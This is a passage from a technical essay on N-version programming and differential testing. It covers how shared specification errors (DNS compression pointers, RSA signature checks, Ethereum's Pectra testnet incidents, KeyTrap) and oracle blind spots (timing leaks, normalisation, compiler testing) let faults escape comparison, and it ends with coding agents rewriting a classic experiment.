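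Another test is to take an input that triggers a known fault in one version and run it on the others, as Gashi and colleagues did with their scripts. If several products fail on the same obscure input, shared code is a likely explanation, but not the only one. CoreCrypto and the Keccak code both looped forever on inputs of more than 4 GiB, although they had no common source. If none of the others fails, the versions may still share other code.

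Mouha's slides include a way to search for the fault directly. CodeQL, a tool that searches code by its structure, has a query for additions that can overflow before a comparison, as in the Keccak code. Such a search can find the dangerous pattern whether the programmer copied it or wrote it independently, but someone must already know the pattern. Records of a program's origins cannot show that two programmers learned the same wrong method or misread the same sentence of a standard.

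## Specifications that are misread in the same way or are themselves wrong

Teams that share no code still work from the same specification, so a defect in it can affect all their programs. If the specification leaves a question open, most implementers may choose the same wrong answer. If it only implies that a check is required, or states this where few implementers look, many may omit the check. A few implementers usually get these cases right, so comparing enough versions can reveal a disagreement. But if the specification is clear and wrong, every version that follows it fails in the same way, and comparing those versions does not reveal the error.

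### Early evidence from reactor software

The first experiments with several versions already suggested that the specification was a source of shared faults. In the German reactor-protection project, Bishop counts ten cases in which two of the three versions had the same fault. The main defects in such specifications were omissions and ambiguities. Programmers had to decide for themselves what to do in these places, and they sometimes made the same wrong choice. Using different programming languages seems to have had little effect on how often this happened.

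PODS is a clearer case because its programmers were experienced and its quality control was good, yet all seven of its faults came from the specification. Two of them produced wrong majorities. The other five each occurred in only one version, because the three teams had interpreted the text differently. These were easier to detect, since a misreading in one version makes its output differ from the other two, and the majority is still correct.

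Comparing the three PODS versions couldn't have revealed a fault common to all of them. In a follow-up project, researchers repeated the exercise and compared their new programs with the final PODS programs, which they had regarded as perfect. This exposed a fault that the old programs shared. Bishop attributes the fault to an incorrect acceptance test, which is in effect part of the specification because a program must pass it to be accepted.

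### A check that the text only implies

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. A DNS message stores a name as a series of labels, each preceded by a byte that gives its length. To save space, the DNS standard RFC 1035 lets the sender replace a name, or the end of one, with a *compression pointer*, two bytes that give the position of the same text elsewhere in the message. RFC 1035 defines the target as "a prior occurance of the same name" and limits a label to 63 bytes and a whole name to 255.

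A careful reader can work out the necessary checks from these sentences: the target must lie inside the message and before the name that refers to it, and the assembled name must fit into 255 bytes. But the sentences describe well-formed messages, and a programmer must also handle malformed ones. Dashevskyi (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in DNS RR Processing*, points out that RFC 1035 contains no explicit warning against following pointers blindly.

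Dashevskyi describes what happens when code follows DNS compression pointers without checking them. A pointer can refer to position 16,383, although RFC 1035 limits a message sent over UDP to 512 bytes, so the program reads unrelated memory. A pointer at position 12 that refers to position 12 sends the program into an endless loop. If the label "test" starts at position 12 and the pointer after it leads back to 12, the program copies "test" repeatedly until it writes past the end of its 255-byte buffer. An attacker may be able to use this overflow to run code on the device.

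*NAME:WRECK* (dos Santos, Dashevskyi and colleagues, 2021) reported how 15 TCP/IP stacks handle these pointers. A TCP/IP stack is the software that connects a device to a network.

| Handling of compression pointers | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Treck, uIP, PicoTCP, FreeBSD, IPnet, NetX, Nucleus NET |
| Secure | FNET, cycloneTCP, uC/TCP-IP, FreeRTOS+TCP, OpenThread, Zephyr |
| Not supported | Nut/Net, lwIP |

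Seven of the 13 stacks that support the feature got it wrong. The report also lists 14 vulnerabilities of this kind published between 2000 and 2020, in products as different as a Cisco telephone and the VLC media player. Copied code may explain some of them, but probably not a pattern that spans so many companies and two decades. Zephyr's stack was originally based on uIP, which is vulnerable, but Zephyr is not.

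The programmers probably understood the sentence but didn't consider that a sender might violate it. The trade publication SC Media called the problem a common misinterpretation of the DNS standards, which seems slightly inaccurate because "prior" has only one sensible meaning here.

Comparing the stacks would have worked well if a tester had thought to send a bad pointer. If the tester had picked three of the 13 stacks at random, all three would have been vulnerable in 35 of 286 cases, or about 12%. In another 7%, all three would have been secure, leaving nothing to find. In the remaining 81%, at least one stack would have handled the message properly while another looped or crashed. Ordinary traffic contains only valid pointers, though, so comparing the stacks on it would have shown nothing.

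Dashevskyi wrote the memo to spare other programmers these mistakes, but one of its rules is wrong. The rule requires a pointer's target to have a lower position than the pointer, which according to the memo makes loops impossible. In the "test" example, the pointer is at position 17 and its target at 12, so the message passes the check, but the program still loops. To prevent loops, the target would have to come before the start of the name that the program is reading. Two other rules in the memo, never to follow a pointer twice and to stop at 255 bytes, do end the loop. But programmers who trusted the first rule alone would all write the same bug.

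RSA signatures have a similar history. To check a signature in the older PKCS #1 v1.5 format, the verifier raises it to a public power. The result should be a block of bytes containing fixed padding followed by the fingerprint of the message, with nothing after it. The standard tells the verifier to build the expected block itself and compare the two in full. Because this comparison covers every byte, the standard needed no separate rule against extra bytes at the end. Many programmers instead wrote code that skipped the padding, read the fingerprint and ignored any bytes after it.

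In 2006 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to forge RSA signatures when the public exponent is 3 and the verifier ignores any bytes after the hash. The forger writes a block with short padding and the right hash, leaves the remaining bytes free, and takes the cube root. The root is rarely a whole number, but rounding it changes only the bytes that the verifier ignores. OpenSSL and Mozilla's NSS library both had this flaw, so both would have accepted such a forgery. In 2014 Antoine Delignat-Lavaud and a team at Intel separately found another forgery that NSS accepted because it misread lengths inside the block. Random testing is very unlikely to find these flaws, because a random signature practically never produces valid padding, so every verifier rejects it.

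### A majority with the wrong address

Ethereum, a blockchain, comes close to N-version programming in daily use. Many computers keep the same ledger and extend it block by block. Their operators choose among several programs, called clients, which different teams have written from common specifications. *Execution clients* run the transactions in a block and check whether the block is valid. *Validators*, who have deposited money as a stake, then vote on the blocks, with each vote weighted by stake. A stretch of the chain becomes *justified* when two thirds of the stake has voted for it. It becomes *finalised*, and practically irreversible, when the next stretch is justified too.

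On 24 February 2025, developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a public test network. *Supply validator deposits on chain* (Kalinin and Ryan, 2022) had specified one part of the upgrade, EIP-6110, which made execution clients responsible for finding new validators' deposits. Clients do this by reading the events (log entries) of an on-chain program called the deposit contract, so they need its address. The draft gave only one address, labelled "Mainnet" (the network that handles real money), but Holesky's deposit contract had a different address.

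| Execution client | Deposit address it used on Holesky | First block with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Geth | none set | accepted |
| Besu | the main network's | accepted |
| Nethermind | wrong | accepted |
| Erigon | right | rejected |
| Reth | right | rejected |

Sigma Prime, the company behind the Lighthouse client, names Geth, Nethermind and Besu in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* as the clients that accepted the invalid block. Geth's developers explain in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had not set an address for Holesky. Besu used the main network's address whenever it had no other, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025). Ferrin (2025) writes in *EIP-7910* that four out of six clients were misconfigured but doesn't name them. The accounts that name the clients agree on three out of five.

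Geth and Besu had different faults but failed identically. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* explains that the misconfigured clients processed the deposit with an empty list of requests. A client gets an empty list whether it looks at the wrong address or at none. Erigon and Reth found the deposit, detected that it was missing from the block's list, and rejected the block.

The majority was wrong in this case, and weighting votes by stake made it larger, because most of the stake ran on the three faulty clients. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that 71% of the eligible stake voted for the invalid chain, which justified it. ChainSafe had paired all its own validators with Geth. One more such vote would have finalised the chain. Luck helped prevent this, because an unrelated bug had kept some of ChainSafe's validators offline. The Lighthouse team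 also shut its validators down early, and ChainSafe did the same about an hour and a half after the upgrade.

Three days later, only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). The programs that count votes follow the chain with the most voting weight, so they kept returning to the invalid one. Several teams had to add an option to reject a particular block regardless of the votes. Validators who had voted for the invalid chain couldn't simply switch, because Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by *slashing*, which takes part of the validator's stake and expels the validator. According to the *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* of 26 February, the valid chain was producing blocks at 12–25% of the normal rate.

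On 28 February the developers asked validators to switch anyway and accept the penalty. EtherWorld estimates that this slashed 400,000 of them. CryptoSlate's *Holesky testnet revival bolsters Ethereum's Pectra upgrade mission* reports that Holesky finalised again on 10 March. By then so many validators were leaving that the exit queue was a year long, and the developers opened a new test network, Hoodi, for the tests Holesky could no longer support, according to Nixo (2025) in *Checkpoint*.

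A differential test could have prevented all this. Of the ten possible pairs of the five clients, six contain one faulty client and one correct one, and each of these pairs would have disagreed on a single block with a deposit, run with Holesky's settings. Of the ten possible groups of three clients, nine would have reported a difference, but the majority would have been wrong in seven of the ten. Someone who trusted the majority would probably have asked the developers of Erigon or Reth to fix their client.

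Kalinin and Ryan labeled the address in the specification as the main network's, and two teams interpreted the label correctly. Besu's developers found fault with both the specification and the clients. They recommended that specifications include the settings for test networks, and that clients stop with an error when a value is missing instead of falling back on a default.

### When every client followed the specification

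Nine days after the Holesky upgrade, developers activated Pectra on a second test network, Sepolia, where another sentence in the same specification turned out to be wrong. Kalinin and Ryan had written that the deposit contract emits only deposit events, so clients don't need to filter them. This is true on the main network. On Sepolia, though, only holders of a special token may make deposits, and each deposit also transfers a token, which emits another event.

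*Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, by the Geth developer van der Wijden (2025), reports that all the execution clients on Ethereum's Sepolia network treated a block as invalid because they expected 576 bytes of deposit data and found 32. EIP-6110 required them to do so. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) told operators to install new releases of all five clients. Until then, no client could include a deposit, and many blocks on the network were empty. Unlike Holesky, Sepolia never lost finality, because the clients agreed with each other throughout. Comparing the five clients' results on a Sepolia deposit beforehand would therefore have revealed no difference.

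The developers believed that only trusted parties could trigger the fault, since nobody else had tokens. They replaced the offending transactions, and full blocks returned for a few minutes. But the token standard lets anyone transfer zero tokens, even someone who owns none, and such a transfer also emits an event. An outsider sent one from a newly funded account, and the blocks were empty again. A unanimous failure like this is very useful to an attacker because one input stops every client, so choosing another client does not help.

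When every version shares a fault, the first one to be corrected disagrees with all the others. Van der Wijden and the other developers arranged for everyone to install the correction at 14:00 UTC, since a gradual rollout would have split the chain. The team behind the Lodestar client accidentally installed the corrected Geth an hour or two early, and its validators missed blocks until the team went back to the faulty release.

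The repair after Holesky may have hidden the second fault. Geth had also been missing the deposit address for Sepolia, so it would have ignored the contract's events and built the block, while a client with the right address would have stopped with an error. Once Geth had the right address, both clients failed in the same way. Comparing them before the repair would have produced a report that led developers to both problems.

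Sepolia carries no real money, and its unusual contract meant that the fault could not occur on the main network. KeyTrap (CVE-2023-50387) shows that the same thing can happen to systems in everyday use. Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner disclosed it in February 2024. It concerns DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS. Each signature identifies its key by a 16-bit tag, which several keys can share. The standard therefore requires a validating server to try every key with a matching tag until one works. An attacker can publish many keys with the same tag and many invalid signatures. With 300 of each, the server has to make 300 × 300 = 90,000 attempts for one response.

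A single malicious response could occupy some servers for as long as 16 hours. All the widely used implementations were vulnerable because they followed a rule in the standard that keeps a chance collision between tags from making a valid signature fail. Comparing the servers' answers would not have revealed the problem, since every server eventually correctly rejects the invalid signatures. Developers responded by limiting the number of attempts, which does not strictly follow the standard.

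### Writing the specification twice

In the early days of N-version programming, C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues proposed having two specifications written independently, so that a mistake in one would not reach every version. PODS used two specifications for its three programs, and an early experiment by Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications for 18 programs.

Bishop was not convinced that writing a second specification is worth doing routinely. Relatively formal notations did reduce omissions and ambiguities, but they help just as much when there is only one specification. How far a second specification would reduce common design faults was uncertain. The two specifications might also not be equivalent, in which case they could cause differences between the programs. Bishop expected projects to use one good specification in practice unless someone could prove two of them equivalent.

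That objection is strong for a system that votes while it runs. It is weaker for testing, where a difference between two specifications is a finding, if somebody has the authority to decide which is right. The more serious limit is that both specification authors may learn about the task from the same source. A second author of EIP-6110 who had also studied only the main network's contract would probably have written the same sentence about its events. Bishop calls this outcome "high conformity to the wrong specification". He suggested putting the diversity at a higher level, such as in a second protective system that works on a different principle.

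Using two specifications also doesn't help with mistakes that programmers make when the specification is sound. Knight and Leveson attributed their shared faults to such mistakes, and the errors with cosines and 180-degree angles support this explanation. According to Bishop, they ruled out the specification because of a careful independent review and experience from an earlier experiment with the same problem. These are good reasons to think that the specification was clear, but they don't establish that it described the right behavior. The experiment couldn't have tested that, because the gold program followed the same specification.

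Bishop also describes a cause of joint failures that is neither a programmer's common mistake nor a defect in the text. When the ORs in the launch specification hide internal errors, they hide them in every version on the same inputs, so the errors that do show tend to coincide. Suppose that two versions have unrelated faults, which wrongly make a condition true with probabilities *a* and *b*. Either error changes the output only if the correct output is false, which has probability *P*₀. If the three events are independent, the versions fail with probabilities *aP*₀ and *bP*₀, and they fail together with probability *abP*₀. Dividing this by the product of the two failure rates gives

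*abP*₀ / (*aP*₀ × *bP*₀) = 1/*P*₀.

If the correct output is false on one input in 20, the versions fail together 20 times as often as their failure rates suggest, even if their internal errors are independent. Bishop estimates that this masking could raise joint failures in the launch programs by a factor of ten to a hundred, and Knight and Leveson observed a factor of ten. The estimate shows only that masking could have a substantial effect, since the programs also shared real mistakes. The versions written for the NASA navigation task also failed together, although that task has little scope for masking.

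### Learning about the text from the outputs

In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) tie each test to a sentence in the specification, so a tester can trace a difference between implementations back to that sentence. They have a language model go through a network standard section by section and copy out every sentence that restricts the input, following references to other sections where necessary. The model then writes tests just inside and just outside each limit, and a program runs them on several implementations.

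Singha and colleagues tested 38 implementations of five protocols and found hundreds of differences per protocol. Some were bugs, some came from wrong settings, and others were cases where the standard arguably allowed several behaviours. The researchers reported 42 anomalies, and developers have acknowledged 26 of them as bugs.

The standard for web addresses advises rejecting an encoded zero byte "if the application is not expecting to receive raw data". Most web servers answer a request containing one with an error marking the request as invalid or the page as missing. Caddy reported an internal failure instead, and h2o redirected the browser to an equivalent address, which triggered another redirect, in an endless loop. The standard leaves the decision to the programmer, so some variation was to be expected, but an endless loop is a bug under any interpretation.

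The other case involves BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. A router must reject a route that already contains its own network's number, because the traffic would loop. A separate document, RFC 5065, extends this rule to groups of networks that share a number. Two of the implementations tested rejected a route that the extended rule prohibits, but GoBGP accepted it. The text is clear in this case, and GoBGP's developers corrected the program.

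The way the versions divide is a weaker clue than it may appear. An even split does not always mean that the specification is ambiguous, and a lone dissenter does not always mean that its implementer made a mistake. The five PODS faults that affected only one version all came from the specification, and on Holesky the two dissenting clients were right. Someone therefore has to reread the relevant sentence of the specification however the versions divide.

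Comparing something earlier than the final result, such as each implementation's settings, can also help. After Holesky, Ferrin proposed that every client report its settings on request. The Ethereum Foundation's *Testing eth_config* (2025) describes two tests that use these reports. One checks each client's settings against the network's configuration file. The other, called majority mode, needs no file and flags any client whose settings differ from the majority's.

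On Holesky, majority mode would probably have done better than a vote on blocks. The three faulty clients produced the same result for the block, but Geth had no address and Besu had the main network's. At most two of the three can have had the same wrong setting, which is not a majority of the five clients. If three clients had copied the same wrong address, majority mode would have flagged the two correct ones, and if all five had copied it, majority mode would have flagged nothing. Checking the clients against the configuration file would catch the error in both cases, unless the file itself were wrong.

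When versions agree on an input whose handling the specification leaves open, their programmers probably interpreted the specification in the same way. This is evidence that the wording is clear, at least to people with similar training, but not that it is correct. If every version accepts an input that the specification forbids, they all omit a check, and the tester can discover this only by comparing the outputs with the specification. Singha and colleagues' tests would suit this comparison because each input is labelled as barely valid or barely invalid.

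When every implementation follows the same rule, the tester has to examine the rule's assumptions. Kalinin and Ryan stated their assumption that the deposit contract emits only one kind of event. Anyone could have checked that against Sepolia's contract without running a client.

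## Bugs that the comparison does not observe

A comparison can also miss a fault that only one version has, because a testing tool never compares everything that two programs do. Somebody has to choose which inputs to generate, what to record, how to tidy the recordings before comparing them, and which differences to ignore. In practice a differential oracle therefore follows a rule closer to this one:

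report *x* when *N*(*O*₁(*x*)) ≠ *N*(*O*₂(*x*)), for *x* in *D*, unless the difference is on the ignore list.

*D* is the set of inputs that the generator can produce. *O*₁(*x*) and *O*₂(*x*) are what the tool records when each version runs on *x*, and *N* is the *normalisation* applied to those records. The choice of inputs, of what to record, or of how to normalise it can hide a failure in one version even if the other is entirely correct.

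*DifFuzz* (Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu, 2018) includes two short Java functions that check a typed password against a stored one. The early-exit version rejects the password at once if the lengths differ, and otherwise compares the two byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch. The repaired version goes through every typed byte and records whether any failed to match. If the two passwords have the same length, the functions always return the same answer.

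### Inputs that the generator leaves out

With unequal lengths, the functions can disagree. The repaired version never compares the lengths, so it accepts the first few letters of the right password. It also accepts an empty password, because it has no bytes to compare. The early-exit version rejects both, so one test with an empty password would expose the fault. But the test program in *DifFuzz* cuts each input into pieces of equal length. That works for finding timing leaks, but anyone who reused the program to compare the two functions' answers would never see them differ.

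Testers often have to restrict inputs because the versions don't support the same features. *Massive Stochastic Testing of SQL* (Slutz, 1998) describes RAGS, a Microsoft system that generated random database queries and ran them on several vendors' products. It could generate 3 million statements an hour, more than all the vendors' test libraries combined. Slutz first limited RAGS to a standard core of SQL, but this excluded many important features. When he added more, the products differed on matters such as whether an empty string counts as a missing value, so he added options to stop RAGS from generating some of these statements. *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (2020) calls the small common core a significant drawback of differential testing.

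Test generators for C compilers have to avoid programs that the C standard allows compilers to treat differently. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a generator that produces programs with only one valid meaning, partly by wrapping arithmetic operations in safety checks. At the time, Csmith also left out strings, floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory allocation.

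Some of the excluded programs matter for security. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, which confined untrusted code to a sandbox. After a routine rewrite, one of its safety checks shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which C does not define. The compiler removed the check, and the sandbox lost its protection. C allows the compiler to do this, so a compiler tester is right to ignore such programs.

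### The same answers at different speeds

On passwords of equal length, the early-exit function always gives the right answer, so comparing its answers with those of the repaired version does not reveal that its running time leaks the password. The function takes slightly longer when the first byte is right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can try all 256 values of that byte, keep the slowest and repeat the process for the next byte. A 16-byte password then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

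Comparing the two versions' running times would not be a reliable test either, since correct programs also run at different speeds. When Slutz timed 931 queries on two databases, one took between a sixth of the other's time and 13 times as long, although the two ran on different computers. Nilizadeh and colleagues' tool, DifFuzz, instead runs the same program twice, with the same typed password but two different stored ones, and looks for violations of

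|*c*(*P*(*pub*, *sec*₁)) − *c*(*P*(*pub*, *sec*₂))| < *ε*.

Here *c* is the amount of resources program *P* uses, *pub* is the public input, *sec*₁ and *sec*₂ are the two secrets, and *ε* is the smallest difference in *c* that an attacker could exploit. DifFuzz measures *c* by counting executed instructions. It changes its inputs at random and keeps those that increase the difference. For the early-exit function, it found a difference within 5 seconds and the largest possible one, 47 instructions, within 69 seconds. It found no difference for the repaired function in half an hour.

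The web server Jetty had a similar leak, and its developers replaced the early-exit comparison with one that continues to the end of the shorter string. Unlike the repaired password check above, the new function returns the same answer as the original for every pair of strings, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. The analysis tool Themis classified the repair as safe. But DifFuzz found that one operation inside the loop takes either two or three instructions, depending on whether the characters match. Over long strings, the difference averages 5,454 instructions, about half that of the original. Nilizadeh and colleagues considered both versions safe for short strings.

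They also found early-exit comparisons in Apache FtpServer, a file server. The developers' fixes cut the difference from 47 instructions to 1 in one password check and from 151 to 1 in another, but hardly changed it in a third.

Two analysis tools can also miss the same bug. Themis and an earlier tool, Blazer, both reported that a small program was safe, although its running time still depended heavily on a secret. If the secret was the largest integer Java can store, adding 10 to it gave a negative number, and the program skipped its loops. DifFuzz found this by running the program. However, it does not account for hardware effects, so it would not detect a leak through the processor's cache.

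### Recording more than the output

Memory corruption often leaves the output intact. A program can write past the end of a buffer into memory that it never reads again and still print the right result. Csmith's programs print only a checksum of their non-pointer global variables, computed at the end of the run. If a compiler bug corrupts a local variable whose value never reaches a global one, the checksum doesn't change.

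Tools that check memory accesses during a run can detect memory errors without a second implementation. *Detecting semantic bugs in the Linux kernel using differential fuzzing* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2021) recommends comparison for the bugs these tools miss, where the system misbehaves without crashing or breaking a rule of the language. A project may need both methods. *LOKI*, a study of four blockchain systems, reports 20 new vulnerabilities found with purpose-built oracles, of which 14 were memory errors and 6 were errors in consensus logic.

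Some bugs appear only after more than one transaction. On Ethereum's ledger, an account that never held any money looks the same as an emptied one, but a client may store the two differently in memory. Earlier testing tools set up a ledger, ran one transaction and compared the results, so they tested only one of the possible internal states. In *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing*, Yang, Kim and Chun ran sequences of transactions instead. They found that Geth could give a new account the balance of a deleted one, a bug that takes at least two transactions to trigger, and they found a second Geth bug that takes only one. Four months after they reported the bugs, one of them split Ethereum's main network because some operators were still running an old release.

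A result can also contain too little information to reveal a fault. About half of RAGS's successful queries returned no rows. If two databases both return no rows, their results match, even if one evaluated part of the query wrongly.

Recording something other than the output can expose other kinds of bug. *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs* (2025) reports 24 bugs found by looking for unnecessarily large compiled programs. In one case, GCC reduced a calculation to a constant when optimizing for speed but kept the whole calculation when optimizing for size. Both programs give the same result. *The Unseen Delta* (2026) also treats poor performance as a separate problem from incorrect compilation. In *Finding and Analyzing Compiler Warning Defects*, Sun, Le and Su (2016) compared compiler warnings and found some missing and others mistaken.

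| Kind of bug | Can comparing outputs reveal it? | What to record as well | Another oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in one version | yes | nothing | a known right answer |
| Memory corruption that leaves the output intact | no | memory accesses | a tool that stops the program at an invalid access |
| Secret leaked through timing or response size | no | time or size for two different secrets | a limit on the difference |
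| Private data added to a response | only if the tool compares that part | every byte sent | a tool that tracks where private data goes |
| Excessive use of time or memory | only if the run times out | time and memory used | a fixed limit |
| Damage to stored data | only if a later output depends on it | stored data after each of many steps | a check that cancelled changes leave no trace |
| Missing or false warning | no | the warnings | programs with known mistakes |
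| Rejection for the wrong reason | only if the tool compares the reasons | error codes | inputs that each break one known rule |
| Fault in a feature that only one version has | no | nothing helps | crash detection, or tests written from the specification |

The slow DNS servers in the KeyTrap attack belong in the fifth row.

### Differences that the tool removes or ignores

Databases may return rows in any order unless the query has an ORDER BY clause, so RAGS compared results with a checksum that ignored order. This avoided many false alarms, but some of the queries RAGS generated did have an ORDER BY clause, and for those the checksum could not detect the right rows in the wrong order. RAGS also rounded numbers so that 1.999999 would match 2, which hides any real error smaller than the rounding.

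*RVISmith* (2025) describes a generator of C programs that use RISC-V vector instructions, which operate on many numbers at once. The generated programs replace NaN, the value for an undefined numerical result, with a fixed ordinary value before printing. If a program wrongly computes NaN when built with one compiler and correctly computes that ordinary value when built with another, the printed outputs match and the comparison misses the bug.

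Testers also lose information when they reduce every error to "rejected". Suppose two programs reject a forged signature, one because the signature is wrong and the other because it ran out of memory while reading the message. The second program never checked the signature, so its check could be broken, and it might accept a forged signature on a shorter message.

After normalisation there may still be far too many differences to investigate. *EVMFuzz* (2019) reports a comparison of programs that run Ethereum contracts, in which 1,596 of 253,153 generated contracts produced inconsistent outputs. Manual analysis traced these to five previously unknown security bugs. In a RAGS test of 2,000 queries on four databases, all four agreed on 1,672. On another 134, three agreed and one differed, and in 116 of those cases the same database differed. Slutz considered such queries a great place to look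 for bugs, but added that the fourth database might behave differently by design. A tester who accepted that explanation and filtered out the whole group would also discard any real bugs in it.

Filters can hide a new bug that looks like an expected error. RAGS treated arithmetic errors as expected, because random expressions often divide by zero or overflow. In a test of 25,000 statements on one database, RAGS counted 553 such errors. If the database had wrongly reported an overflow, the count would have risen by one and nobody would have investigated.

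A wrong checksum does not show which compiler bug caused it, and Yang and colleagues had no automatic way to match failing programs to bugs. In *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (2016), Chen, Hu and colleagues examined five GCC bugs that had caused 897 test programs to fail. One bug accounted for 877 of the programs, and three of the others for one each. Someone who picked ten of those programs at random would have about an 80% chance of seeing only the most common bug. Chen and colleagues separated the bugs by finding the compiler change that made each program work, which is possible only after developers have fixed the bug. Yang and colleagues preferred to have the frequent bugs fixed quickly so that the rare ones would become visible.

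### The good record of C compilers

Despite these losses, comparison has worked well for C compilers. Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs in three years and found wrong output from every compiler they tested. They never saw the same wrong output from a majority of compilers, or even from two unrelated ones. They would have noticed a wrong majority because they checked the failing programs by hand.

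Regehr, one of the group, concluded that engineers worried about compiler bugs in a safety-critical device could compile its program with several compilers, run the compiled programs on separate processors and take a vote on their outputs. This avoids the main cost of N-version programming, because the compilers already exist. Regehr had half expected to find several compilers with the same bug, copied from a flawed description in a textbook or a well-known paper, but found no such case.

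Chen and colleagues measured how many bugs are missed by comparing compilers. They tested old releases of GCC and LLVM for 90 hours with each of three methods. The first compared the two compilers with each other and used Intel's compiler to settle disagreements. The second compared the same compiler's output at different optimisation levels, which control how much the compiler tries to make a program fast or small. The third compared programs that should behave identically because they differ only in code that never runs. Together the methods found 41 bugs, and the misses below are counted only among those.

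| What the method compares | Found in 90 hours | Missed | Found when all methods used the same programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different compilers | 26 | 15 | 34 |
| Different optimisation levels | 31 | 10 | 28 |
| Equivalent programs | 16 | 25 | 16 |

Most of the 15 misses probably occurred because comparing compilers was slow. It took 11 compilations per program, whereas comparing optimisation levels took five and tested more than twice as many programs. When all the methods used the same programs, comparing compilers found the most bugs, and neither of the other two methods found a bug that no other method found.

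This result also offers a limited check for shared faults. If GCC and LLVM had both made the same mistake at a high optimisation level, their outputs would have agreed, but each would have differed from its own unoptimised output. Comparing optimisation levels would have found a bug that comparing compilers missed. No bug was found by that method alone, which suggests such shared mistakes were rare. The check doesn't cover faults that affect every optimisation level. It also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, because Chen and colleagues counted only bugs that developers later fixed.

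Optimisation levels of one compiler share most of their code, so comparing them can miss bugs in that shared code. Five LLVM bugs were found only by comparing LLVM with another compiler. Yang and colleagues give the example of a GCC version supplied with Ubuntu Linux that compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to "true" at every optimisation level.

*RVISmith* reports a similar ranking. Comparing compilers or optimisation levels could reveal all 13 new bugs it describes, while comparing equivalent programs revealed only four, all of them crashes. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) names shared bugs as a limitation of comparing compilers and reports five bugs found without a second compiler. Finding them this way doesn't show that the compilers shared any of them.

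### Four compilers against Fermat

In 2010, Regehr had published a counterexample to the good record. A short C program searches for positive whole numbers up to 1,000 that satisfy *a*³ = *b*³ + *c*³, and reports that it has disproved Fermat's Last Theorem if it finds any. There are none, so the program should search forever. Regehr found that the Intel, Sun, Open64 and LLVM compilers all produced programs that stopped and reported a disproof. GCC and Wind River's Diab compiler preserved the endless search, but a majority vote among the six would still have chosen the wrong answer.

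The four compilers removed the search because nothing later in the program used its variables. The function still had to return a value, and the statement returning 0 was unreachable because it came after the endless loop. The compilers therefore kept the other exit, which returned 1 to indicate that the search had succeeded.

In *Compilers and Termination Revisited*, Regehr blames an unclear sentence in the C standard, which those vendors, but not Regehr, read as permission to end such loops. LLVM's developers agreed that the behaviour was a bug and fixed it. The case therefore resembles the shared readings of a specification more than a set of unrelated programming errors.

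It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' statement, which covers only programs that Csmith generated. About 10% of those programs apparently ran forever, and the group found some compilers that wrongly made them terminate. But in its largest experiment, which ran a million programs through many releases of GCC and LLVM, the group counted a test only if every compiled program finished within five seconds. This rule excluded any test in which one compiler preserved an endless loop and another removed it.

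### Why compilers look better than the missile-launch programs

Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers fail separately because most of their bugs are in the optimiser. Each compiler translates C into its own internal language before optimising it, so programmers at different companies are solving different problems. Regehr guesses that more of the difficulty in Knight and Leveson's task lay close to the specification, where everyone faced the same problem. This fits the faults the students shared, such as forgetting the 180-degree case.

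The choice of inputs probably helps too. Csmith avoids the places where the C standard is open to interpretation, and at the time it generated no floating-point arithmetic, the source of the cosine mistake in the missile-launch programs. Regehr thought that compilers might well share failures in rarely used features that the group hadn't tested, such as control of floating-point rounding. *RVISmith* later found faults in that area in all three compilers it tested. Vector functions with an explicit rounding mode gave wrong results with GCC and Alibaba's XuanTie, and crashed programs compiled with LLVM. XuanTie is based on GCC and LLVM, so shared code may explain part of the overlap.

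Compilers also had fewer opportunities to fail together. In the million-program experiment, LLVM 2.7 produced wrong code for about 300 programs and GCC 4.5.0 for about 54. If their failures were independent, both would fail on

300 × 54 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.016

programs in a million. Even if they failed together ten times as often as that, the excess that Knight and Leveson observed, it would happen only about once in six million programs. Knight and Leveson had 351 pairs of versions in which to look for joint failures, and their average version failed about 700 times in a million. The compiler record is still good evidence, because the group tested for three years and some older releases failed much more often. But it shows that joint failures were rare, which is a weaker claim than independence.

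Finally, compiler developers can turn a shared failure into correct behaviour by changing the standard. Dividing the most negative integer by −1 leaves a remainder of 0, and Regehr thought the 1999 C standard required compilers to return that 0. Most compilers treated the operation as undefined, and the committee revised the standard to match.

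## Programs written by language models as independent versions

Compilers exist in several versions, but most programs don't, and the cost of writing extra versions kept N-version programming largely confined to aircraft, railways and reactors. A language model can write another version of a small program in minutes. It also comes close to Eckhardt and Lee's picture of a programmer as a random draw, because it generates text partly at random and so usually writes a different program when given the same prompt again. These programs can still fail on the same inputs, and different models may resemble each other because their developers train them on much of the same public code.

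### Knight and Leveson's task given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. They used five agent systems with 23 models between them, and asked each combination to write the missile-launch program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. Every agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples, the function for comparing real numbers and a short note on formats.

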